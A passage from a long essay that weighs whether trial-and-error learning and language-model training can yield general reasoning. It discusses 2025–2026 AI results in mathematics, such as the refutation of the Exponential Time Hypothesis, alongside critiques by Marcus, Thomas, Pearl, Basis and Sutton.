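Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among behaviours that something else has supplied. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. Psychologists who trained pigeons to peck a lighted key for food learned only later that pigeons peck lighted keys in the dark without any reward. AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of the game, a representation of the board, a list of legal moves and a search procedure, so it did not have to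 discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Roitblat argues that a general intelligence would have to work out for itself how to represent a new problem, which so far people had always done for the machine.

Critics are right to call the hypothesis circular, since it would fit whatever abilities an agent turned out to have. The conjecture about trial and error makes a prediction, but a weak one. It doesn't specify how much experience an agent needs, so its supporters can attribute any failure to too little training.

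Language models weaken the point about AlphaZero, because nobody gives them a list of legal moves. They can write any text at all, and pretraining makes sensible continuations likely. But they learn what to write from human text, and Silver and colleagues themselves doubted that learning from human data could go much beyond what people already do. RLVR starts with a model trained by imitation and trains it further by trial and error. Its environment is much simpler than a squirrel's, often just a problem and a verdict on the answer. If agents learn the abilities their environment requires, then rewards for mathematics and programming should produce skill in those subjects, and other abilities only as far as the problems require them.

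### What language models suggest about learning

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues from what trained systems can already do. He claims that language models are the only general artificial reasoners, by a modest standard. A system has to draw reasonably good inferences across most of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other people's goals, and do more than repeat its training text. In one example, GPT-4 worked out that a roll of toilet paper placed on a table with one short leg would probably roll towards the low side and might fall off. Networks that play games or recognise faces can do one thing extremely well, but they cannot combine knowledge from several subjects in this way.

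Rothschild attributes the difference to the economy of language. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. Fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, and nearly all of them describe things the owner doesn't need to know, such as the thief's coat. Text gives a network far fewer possibilities to consider and leaves out most of the irrelevant detail.

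The essay also says that it would be refuted by a system, trained without language, that continued videos in ways requiring a grasp of causes, purposes and numbers, or by a game-playing system without language that learned new games as fast as people do. This makes its argument easier to test than that of *Reward is enough*, but the argument supports a narrower conclusion. If language is what makes general inference manageable, learning succeeded with the help of a symbol system that people had developed over a very long time.

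In a later essay Rothschild considers whether the learning process itself is too simple. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, connects deep learning with associationism, the view that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. An influential version from 1972, the Rescorla–Wagner model, can be written for a single signal as

ΔV = α(λ − V)

V is how strongly an animal expects food when it hears a bell, λ is what happens (1 if food comes, 0 if not), and α sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.2 and food always follows the bell, each round removes 20% of the remaining error, so the expectation rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.488, and reaches about 0.89 after ten rounds. Neural networks also learn by many small corrections that reduce an error. The advantage in GRPO, a reward minus an average, is similar in form to the error λ − V.

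Rothschild's main observation is that researchers have turned very different problems into problems of this kind. The same learning rule works for all of them. In language modelling, the text supplies the correct answer. For image generation, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then make new pictures by removing noise step by step. A game-playing program learns to predict how promising a position is, and corrects each prediction towards the one it makes a little later.

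This undermines an old argument for giving up on such systems. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks this position is no longer plausible, because networks trained by gradual correction now do much of what he ruled out.

But a method that is stronger than its critics thought may still have limits. Rothschild points out that the networks' structure goes well beyond anything the associationists imagined, and that what training produces is not itself a simple association machine. A language model that works through a problem step by step is doing something quite different from the slow adjustment that trained it. As an example of the method falling short, Rothschild notes that deep networks trained on plentiful observations of moving bodies do not recover Newton's laws.

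### The record in mathematics and physics

*Language and Thought* conceded in 2025 that language models were weak at logic, mathematics and long arguments. The models have since improved most in those areas.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score.

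Olympiad problems are difficult, but they are made for teenagers to solve in a few hours. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, includes a set called Tier 4 that is meant to be hard for professional mathematicians. The best AI score was about 5% when Epoch introduced the set in July 2025. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the set too easy to be useful. Epoch had revised the set between the two scores, so they are not exactly comparable, but the revisions can't account for most of the rise.

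Results in physics are similar. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

Somebody already knows the answer to a test question, so there is always some possibility that it has leaked into the training text. With an open problem there is no answer to leak. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have smooth solutions. On October 6 it released a broad range of further results, and the open problems then fell quickly:

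| Date (2026) | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted |
| Early November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the advantage of quantum computers | Proved |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | Proved with AI |
| November 24 | Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm | Yes |
| November 24 | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on paths along the edges of polyhedra | Refuted |
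| December 4 | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Refuted |

Scott Aaronson, for whom one of these conjectures is partly named, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts described the two problems of November 24 as the two big open problems in optimization. GeekRadar describes the December result in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

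### How AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle consisting of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "the first on, the fourth off or the ninth on", and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in the position named. The goal is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can be translated into this form.

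With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, and 300 switches already give more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers had found ways to avoid trying every setting, but the time these took still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable, and that for some fixed number c greater than 1, every method needs about cⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. Refuting their hypothesis would require a method whose time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every such c. For example, 2 to the power √n grows this slowly. With 10,000 switches it has 31 digits, while 1.1ⁿ has 414.

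OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that one of its models had found such a method. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm counts all the solutions instead of only determining whether one exists. It uses no randomness and works for rules of any fixed length. This also refutes the "strong" version of the hypothesis, which concerns longer rules.

Voss reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on October 16 without human input.

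People posed the question, and afterwards they had to work out what the machine had done. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding, checking and publishing the result. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publishing anything. They also planned a working group to write a proof that people could follow in full.

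OpenAI had checked the proof with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules of logic. Lean cannot check whether the theorem someone typed in is the one they meant to prove. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check the formal statement. Szeider checked it and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

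These algorithms will not solve a scheduling problem any faster. Szeider calculates that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches. The hypothesis was still wrong, because it was about how solving time grows as puzzles become larger without limit.

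### How much of the success belongs to learning

Many of these systems rely partly on proof checkers, programming tools and search, so their results may not show what learning can do by itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus raised this objection the day after OpenAI's October 6 release, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Readers could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go, with Lean checking it at the end, or went back and forth with the checker. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with "no generality whatsoever".

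The same program can play different parts at different times:

| | During training | While solving a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Its adjustable numbers change | It proposes each step |
| Proof checker or software tests | They determine the reward | They can reject faulty attempts |
| Search or repeated attempts | They produce attempts to reward | They produce candidates to check |

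A checker that only sets rewards changes the network during training but is not part of the finished system. Similarly, a student who learned from an answer key can later take an exam without it. When Lean is used this way, it is part of the training, like the answer checks used for DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting skill counts as learned.

It is different when the system consults the checker as it works. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each one. Choosing at random would find the proof once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so no checker could make that method practical. A network that has learned to make the right choice 90% of the time would find it about once in 200 attempts, which makes the search easy. But the other 199 attempts would fail, and without a checker someone would have to find the one correct proof among them. The failure rate that Marcus asks about matters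 because it would show how far the success depends on the checker.

Some results did not depend on one. Google DeepMind's 2025 olympiad system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without translating the problems into a formal system, and finished within the contest's time limit. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model and said they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

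Marcus has a point on the strictest reading of "learning to reason". People wrote Lean's rules of logic by hand, so a system that relies on them for certainty has not learned it. György and colleagues criticize statistical learning for lacking that certainty. But if reasoning is a search, as Nwadike and colleagues define it, Lean only carries out the test at the end. The network learned the hard part, which is choosing the steps. Using search is also consistent with Sutton's essay, because search, like learning, is a general method that improves with more computing.

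Marcus's other doubt, about generality, is harder to answer from mathematics alone. A checker makes a system reliable only where one exists.

### How new the results are

In September 2026, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender objected that the companies were exaggerating. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of their essay *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, they argue that the mathematical breakthroughs Anthropic and OpenAI had announced by then were less novel than they seemed once experts examined them. They also object to the word "superintelligence", which they think helps sell the companies' products.

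The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how hard it can be to say who contributed what. Wright (2026), in *Mathematics Just Got Its First Taste of the AI Job-Pocalypse*, reports that many mathematicians were angry on behalf of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were about to publish their recent progress on a related problem. OpenAI offered Buckmaster partial credit for its solution but tried to exclude Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. The offer suggests that OpenAI saw some connection between the two researchers' work and its own result. The dispute was about credit and did not cast doubt on the proof.

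Gebru and Bender wrote before the results of October to December, which are difficult to describe as old work in a new form. The researchers who proposed the ETH in 1999 had not managed to refute it, and many other results assumed it was true, so specialists would have had every reason to notice a refutation in the existing literature. The proof may still have used familiar methods. Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis within weeks of each other, and people simplified the argument within days, so perhaps the necessary ideas were easier to find than anyone had realised. The same is true of many human discoveries, and it would not make the result any less new.

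### Reasoning that the record leaves out

In all of these cases, people had already stated the problem precisely. Impagliazzo and Paturi chose in 1999 to form a hypothesis about how the solving time for 3-SAT grows, and the tasks in *TheoPhysEval* were well-defined calculations. Choosing a good question is also part of mathematics and science. These results therefore do little to test Roitblat's demand in TechTalks that a general intelligence should formulate problems for itself.

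Most of the record is also deduction. A proof starts from agreed assumptions, while Holmes had to use the mud on Watson's shoe to work out where Watson had been. Scientists do something similar when they build a model to explain observations that several models would fit, and then decide which further observation would distinguish between them. In Rothschild's example, calculating a planet's orbit from Newton's laws is a different task from arriving at the laws by watching planets, and success at the first is little evidence of ability at the second.

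Some questions have answers that no checker could verify, or could verify only years later, such as how to read an ambiguous law or whether a city should build a tram. A language model may well reason competently about these, and *Language and Thought* gives reasons to think it can. But a theorem about 3-SAT is poor evidence either way, because a proof checker such as Lean can't evaluate answers to these questions.

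## The case that learning is too restricted for general reasoning

Critics of learning to reason do not think it is an accident that its successes are concentrated in problems that people had already stated precisely. They blame two limits of training, and in full their argument is:

1. A general reasoner can use evidence of any kind, including observations, testimony, stated rules, experiments and hypothetical cases.
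2. A general reasoner can use any explanatory model, including one that it invents for the occasion.
3. Training uses only examples and rewards (the evidence limit).
4. Training selects from a hypothesis class that people fixed in advance (the model-choice limit).
5. Therefore, training alone does not produce a general reasoner.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. It starts with a pocket calculator, which contains knowledge of arithmetic but never gains more. A language model does gain knowledge during training, but training only adjusts the network's parameters. However they are adjusted, the network can compute only the functions that its structure, list of tokens and maximum text length allow. The first two premises come more from researchers who want to build a general reasoner directly, especially those at the Basis institute.

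### Rain, a sprinkler and dyed water

According to this argument, a general reasoner should be able to handle cases like the following made-up one. On any morning, rain has a probability of 0.3, and a sprinkler runs with a probability of 0.2, independently of the rain. Either one wets the street, and nothing else does. The street is therefore wet with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Someone who sees it wet should raise the probability of rain to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. If a reliable neighbour then says the sprinkler ran, that alone explains the wet street, and the probability of rain returns to 0.3.

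The same small model can take in several kinds of evidence:

| What happens | Kind of evidence | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 0.30 |
| The reasoner sees that the street is wet | Observation | 0.68 |
| The street is wet, and a neighbour says the sprinkler ran | Testimony | 0.30 |
| The street is wet, and a rule that everyone obeys forbids sprinklers | Stated rule | 1.00 |
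| The reasoner wets the street with a hose | Experiment | 0.30 |

It can also be used to answer hypothetical questions. Someone who has seen only the wet street can ask whether the street would still be wet if the sprinkler had been off. That would require rain, so the answer is yes with probability 0.68.

Now suppose the neighbour doesn't know whether the sprinkler ran, but says that its water is dyed blue. The model has variables for rain, the sprinkler and the wetness of the street, but none for colour. The reasoner has to add one, along with a rule that puddles are blue if the sprinkler ran and clear if only rain fell. The probability of rain is still 0.68, but the reasoner can now learn more by checking the colour of the puddles. They are blue with probability 0.45, in which case the probability of rain falls back to 0.30. If they are clear, it must have rained.

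A designer could have included colour from the start, but the next piece of news might concern a burst water main or a film crew, and nobody can list every possibility beforehand. Scientists have the same difficulty. *Learning salon* (2021), a set of notes on a talk by the Basis co-founder Zenna Tavares, describes a small program that Galileo might have had in mind when he looked at the moon. The program first chooses between a smooth sphere and a rugged surface, then adds colouring or relief, and finally produces the image an observer would see. The telescope supplied a new kind of evidence, and the notes suggest, with a question mark, extending the program with a new language.

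### Universal reasoning

Tavares calls the goal universal reasoning. The summary of another Tavares talk, *Blueprints for a Universal Reasoning Machine*, defines it as the aim to "express all forms of knowledge and automate all forms of inference", whatever the subject and however large the problem. Basis' *Our work* lists several kinds of knowledge, including large and small amounts of data, interactions, experiments and the unwritten knowledge of human experts. One of the institute's projects develops systems that write programs to explain what they observe, and that also build the languages for those programs. With a new language, a system could describe things that its earlier programs had no terms for, as the first model of the street had no term for colour.

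The institute Basis wrote its founding document in 2022, and 范 (2025), in *Basis*, reproduces much of it beside a Chinese translation. The document calls for going beyond engines that "just learn patterns from data or manipulate abstract symbols", so it also criticizes older, hand-coded AI. Basis planned to write knowledge as programs in languages that can express cause and uncertainty, and to draw conclusions from them by applying the laws of probability approximately. Since computing power is scarce, the system would also have to decide which calculations were worth doing. Learned components would do much of the approximating, so Basis accepts learning as part of reasoning but objects to treating it as the whole.

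Reasoning needs learning because ideal reasoning takes a great deal of computation. *Learning and Reasoning* describes a doctor who could in principle work out the best sequence of questions, tests and treatments by reasoning alone. The doctor would need to know the costs and effects of every action, the probabilities linking every disease to every symptom, and the patient's preferences. Even with all this knowledge, the calculation is often infeasible. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) proposes one way to reduce the computation, which is to build a small probabilistic model for each question as it comes up. A model of a wet street, for example, can leave out nearly everything else in the city. The paper also suggests that future systems should learn from which of their models succeeded, and add useful concepts to the language they build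 models in.

### Why examples are a narrow kind of evidence

*Learning as conditional inference* treats learning as a special class of inference in which a fixed unknown, the hypothesis h, generates a sequence of observations. The learner infers the probability of h given the observations x₁, …, xₙ. Reasoning is broader because a reasoner can infer the probability of h given any statement, including one like the rule against sprinklers, which is not another observation of a street.

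A stated rule also covers every morning at once, whereas a learner that had seen a thousand mornings without a sprinkler would still have to allow for one on the next. György and colleagues accept that a learner must rely on examples where data alone define the task, as in recognising images. But they demand complete correctness in deductive reasoning, because its rules are clear and its set of right answers is well defined.

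Thomas describes learning as narrow because few kinds of error change the network. During pretraining, the only one that does is giving too low a probability to the token that came next, and during reward training it is getting a low reward. An internal contradiction or a missing variable changes the network only if it affects that probability or reward. After training, the network's mistakes usually don't change it.

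This account of the training signal is accurate, but the examples are texts, and texts can contain any kind of evidence. A by-law against sprinklers is another sequence of tokens to predict, and a network must take it into account to predict well what people in that town write about sprinklers. A learner that sees only rows of measurements is much more limited in the evidence it can use.

### Seeing and doing

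Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, made the best-known argument that passive examples are not enough. Pearl distinguishes observing that something is true from making it true, which he writes as do(·). In the street example, P(rain | wet) is 0.68, but P(rain | do(wet)) is only 0.30, because hosing the street overrides the usual causes of wetness and does not affect the weather.

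A learner that has only records of past events cannot always predict the effects of an action. Suppose the records show whether it rained and whether the street was wet each morning, but not whether the sprinkler ran. In one model, rain falls on 30% of mornings and always wets the street, which is also wet on 20% of the mornings without rain. In another, the street gets wet on 44% of mornings for reasons other than rain, and a wet street then causes rain 68% of the time, while a dry one never does. Both models predict a wet street with rain on 30% of mornings, a wet street without rain on 14%, and a dry street without rain on 56%, so no number of these records can distinguish them. But if somebody hoses the street every morning, the first model predicts rain on 30% of mornings and the second on 68%.

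The second model is absurd, but nothing in the records shows this. Thomas cites a proof that a network able to fit any function faces the same obstacle. Thomas also argues that updating probabilities cannot overcome it, because updating only shifts probability among the hypotheses in a model, whereas an intervention changes one of the model's mechanisms.

This objection is sound against learning from observation alone. Language models, however, learn from text written by people who have intervened in the world. Plenty of that text states that rain wets streets, and some of it reports experiments. Reinforcement learning goes further, since each attempt is an action and the reward is one of its effects. But the experiments in RLVR show only which solutions a checker accepts, not what happens when someone hoses a street. A language model depends on people's reports to learn that, unless it can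 run the experiment itself with a tool.

### Learning a game in two hours

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued for causal models by pointing to how quickly people learn. One of their examples in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) was Frostbite, an Atari video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature drops too far. A well-known neural network had learned Frostbite and other games from the screen image and the score. It had about 924 hours of play on each game, compared with about two for a professional games tester, but it scored less than a tenth as much as the tester on Frostbite.

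Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to what people already understand when they start playing and what they learn from the game. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarizes their list of what people start with as intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the ability to build new ideas by combining old ones. With these, a person quickly forms a causal model of the game and can use it for different goals. A player who understands Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, finish just ahead of a friend or lose as fast as possible. The network had learned only how to raise its score, and would have had to train again for each new goal.

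The comparison is now partly out of date. By 2021 a learning program called EfficientZero had a median score slightly above human level on 26 Atari games, after about two hours of play on each. It relied largely on learning a model of each game and planning with it, which supports Lake and colleagues' view that such models are valuable. But the program acquired the models by training. The original comparison was also uneven, because the human tester had decades of earlier experience and the network had none. A language model begins reinforcement learning with a great deal of earlier experience, though that experience is of text.

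### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued in 2024 that people can hold beliefs that the available data do not support, and can then produce the supporting data. They called this mismatch a data–belief asymmetry. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. At the end of the nineteenth century, a forecaster relying on the record of failed machines and the opinions of eminent scientists would have bet against it. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed. They built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes after their 1901 glider produced less lift than the published tables predicted, and they flew in December 1903.

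Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that Felin and Holweg distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from causal reasoning, in which the reasoner uses a theory to form expectations before seeing the data. On this view, language models cannot form such expectations because they lack bodily experience of the world, so they will sometimes confuse cases that look alike but have different causes. Kempt and Lavie reply that language models trained to reason can test a line of thought, notice an error and correct it, which suggests more ability than Felin and Holweg allow. They concede that this way of reasoning remains brittle.

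Flight is a favourable example for Felin and Holweg's argument, since people remember the Wrights and have forgotten most of the inventors who were just as confident and wrong. The brothers stood out because they used their theory to work out what to test. A trained system can also reach a conclusion that its training text makes unlikely, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did when they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a proof could settle that question without new measurements. The argument is stronger for questions such as the Wrights', where the evidence did not exist until somebody built the apparatus.

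### Conjecture and criticism

Thomas offers a more general theory of what training leaves out, based on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Popper held that knowledge grows when people propose conjectures that the evidence does not imply and then try hard to refute them. Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of a goddess whose daughter had gone to the underworld, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a harder explanation to vary because it also implies that Australia has summer during the northern winter.

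Popper and David Miller argued in 1983 that probability cannot take the place of conjecture. If two customers leave a post office, each with an independent 1/2 chance of having muddy shoes, the hypothesis that both have muddy shoes has a probability of 1/4. When the first customer comes out with muddy shoes, that probability rises to 1/2, but only because half of what the hypothesis claimed has now happened. The second customer's chance is still 1/2, so the rise is not evidence of a general pattern.

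The first customer is evidence about the second only if a model connects them. Suppose there are even odds that workmen have dug up the pavement, and that everyone gets muddy if they have and nobody does if they haven't. Then one muddy customer makes it certain that the next will be muddy too. The evidence is powerful because somebody had already thought of the pavement as a possible cause. Thomas acknowledges that many statisticians are content to compare the hypotheses they have. Such comparisons do not depend on Popper and Miller's conclusion, but they do not explain where the hypotheses come from.

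Thomas argues that training cannot give a system ideas from outside its hypothesis class. Some errors are then "unreachable", because the system cannot express the idea that would correct them, and more data of the same kind does not help. Thomas therefore defines AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit. By that standard, a language model can be highly competent with knowledge it has absorbed and still have little intelligence.

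One answer is to make the class of hypotheses wide enough to leave nothing out. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes learners whose class typically includes every process that a computer could simulate, including random ones, so a class fixed in advance need not be narrow. Such a learner usually prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits. An essay in Glass Bead objects that simplicity is a useful guide within a particular theory but arbitrary as a universal principle, and that the method requires unmanageable amounts of computation. Drawing on David Hume's problem of induction, the essay also argues that neither pure induction nor pure deduction could make a general intelligence. Hume's problem is that no inference can both go beyond its premises and guarantee its conclusion. People face the same problem, so it cannot show that machines in particular are unable to reason.

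Thomas also argues that language models may seem to create knowledge in conversation because the person asks the probing questions, brings in outside facts, notices mistakes and keeps the successful answers, so the intelligence is "borrowed". This describes many conversations well, but not how Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm a year after Thomas wrote. Thomas could answer that a theorem is not explanatory knowledge, which by definition accounts for observations through unseen mechanisms. But then the claim would no longer cover mathematics, and the evidence for it would have to come from subjects such as physics or medicine.

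### What training leaves to be done later

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises. The first two are about what a general reasoner can do while it reasons, but the limits are about the process that produced the system. The argument also needs the premise that a system cannot use any kind of evidence or explanatory model that its training did not use.

Language models already give some reason to doubt this. Without any change to its weights, a trained language model can read about the wet street, the neighbour's remark and the dye, write down a new model with a variable for colour, run a short program to calculate the probabilities, and recommend looking at the puddles. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, treat such systems as performing computation even though they execute no program in the usual sense, and ask whether they could solve any computable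 task. On their view, the point of learning is to shorten the search for solutions to new tasks.

Thomas anticipates part of this reply, saying that extra computation at answer time only changes how a system samples from the same network and does not enlarge the hypothesis class. This is true in the technical sense, where the hypothesis class is a set of functions from the text so far to probabilities for the next token. But an explanatory model of a street is not such a function, and a single function with fixed parameters could generate many explanatory models.

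A fixed structure does not rule out generality. A pocket calculator has fixed circuits and can only do arithmetic. A general-purpose computer also has fixed circuits, but given enough memory it can run any program. Thomas relies on this fact to argue that any two general intelligences could in principle recreate each other's knowledge, just as any two universal computers can imitate each other. Whether a trained language model is more like the calculator or the computer depends on what its network can express and what it acquires in training, including whether it learns rules or copies patterns from its examples.

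Thomas's requirement that learning be durable is a better objection. A language model that invents a variable for the dye loses it by the next conversation unless something saves its notes. Thomas counts external memory as a change to the hypothesis class, but one made by engineers rather than the system. Language models do differ here from people, who remember their discoveries and build on them, but this difference shows less about how well a system can reason through a single problem.

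### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution is the standard example of a narrow process producing general intelligence. Natural selection makes genes more common if they lead to more surviving offspring, which is a narrower signal than the text and rewards used to train a language model. It uses no testimony, rules or hypothetical cases, yet it produced people, who use all three and also invent theories. Thomas holds that evolution creates knowledge but has no intelligence, because the knowledge in DNA is not explanatory, and also says that human brains evolved. Thomas therefore in effect admits that a process without general intelligence can produce a general intelligence.

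Evolution is thus a counterexample to the missing premise, at least for kinds of evidence. It is a weaker answer to the model-choice limit, because genomes can grow and evolution produced new organs and new kinds of nervous system, while a language model's structure stays the same throughout a training run. Engineers do change the structure from one model to the next, but then people are doing part of the work.

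The precedent also does not show that the result is likely or achievable with realistic resources. Evolution had billions of years and a physical world full of other organisms to compete with. People also acquire much of their ability to reason after birth, from a culture that took many thousands of years to develop. Language models have an advantage because much of that culture is in their training text.

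### A theorem about agents and their models

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world, however it was trained. The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because the world is its own best model.

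Their agent chooses actions based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain place and then pressing a button, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

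Let P be the true probability that an action in a given situation leads to a given outcome. Richens and colleagues show how to work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a button opens a door half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, the estimate is within 0.24 of the true probability, and if it can handle goals with 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.075. An agent that can handle goals with more steps must therefore have a more accurate model.

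The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which alternative it pursues. In a simplified version, the agent presses the button 100 times and must either get the door to open more than 40 times or get it to open at most 40 times. A competent agent pursues the more probable alternative. By changing the number 40 and noting where the agent switches, an observer can work out how often the door opens, so the way the agent chooses must already contain that information.

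This bears directly on Pearl's objection, because P is the probability of an outcome given an action. An agent that has learned by reward to achieve many long goals must have learned what its actions cause, though it need not have learned everything. For an outcome with a probability of only 1%, the same agent with 101-step goals may be off by 1.5 percentage points, more than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a model at all.

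The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change and the agent sees everything relevant. The wet street example does not meet the last condition, because the problem is to infer rain that nobody saw. The theorem does not cover the dye example either, because its list of states is fixed and the agent never has to add one. It also applies to agents that already achieve many goals, and does not establish whether training will produce them.

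### Learning how an unfamiliar world works

Tavares and others at Basis and several universities built AutumnBench to test whether training produces systems that can investigate something new. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes its 43 small grid worlds, each with objects that follow hidden rules. The person or AI system first explores a world without any reward or score, and can reset it as often as they like, for instance to repeat an experiment. They know what type of test will follow but none of the details.

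Each world then has three tests, for a total of 129. The first is to identify what is in a hidden part of the final scene. The second is to say when the world began to behave differently, after its rules change partway through. The third is to find a sequence of actions that produces a particular arrangement. Scoring depends only on the answers, so a model of the world can take any form.

Warrier and colleagues found that 517 people did substantially better on AutumnBench than five leading AI models of 2025. They attribute the gap to differences in how the two groups explored and revised their beliefs. Critics say training neglects these skills, so AutumnBench supports the critics' view better than an argument from the form of the training signal does. But a gap in 2025 does not show that training could not close it. The AI models may have had little practice at exploring without a goal,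 which more varied training could supply, and AI systems have since improved greatly on other tests.

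## Critics who want a different kind of learning, and how opinion divides

Some of the best-known critics of today's language models have spent their careers on machine learning and expect it to lead to general intelligence. They object that the laboratories train on the wrong material, stop too early or aim at the wrong target.

### Learning that never stops

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks language models only half follow it. They gained a great deal from training on the internet with enormous amounts of computing. But the internet is finite, so he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. He made this case in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

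Sutton's main complaint is that a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, never change while people are using it. He thinks every agent has to keep learning because the world is vastly more complicated than the agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent can hold only a rough approximation suited to the part of the world it is in, and has to revise it when it reaches another part. Sutton also thinks imitation is a poor model of how animals learn. A child can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show the child which muscles to move to say so.

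Laboratories hope to get past the limits of human text with artificial training data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out how to fly this way before they could produce useful training data for the drone, but they would not need to if it learned from its own flights.

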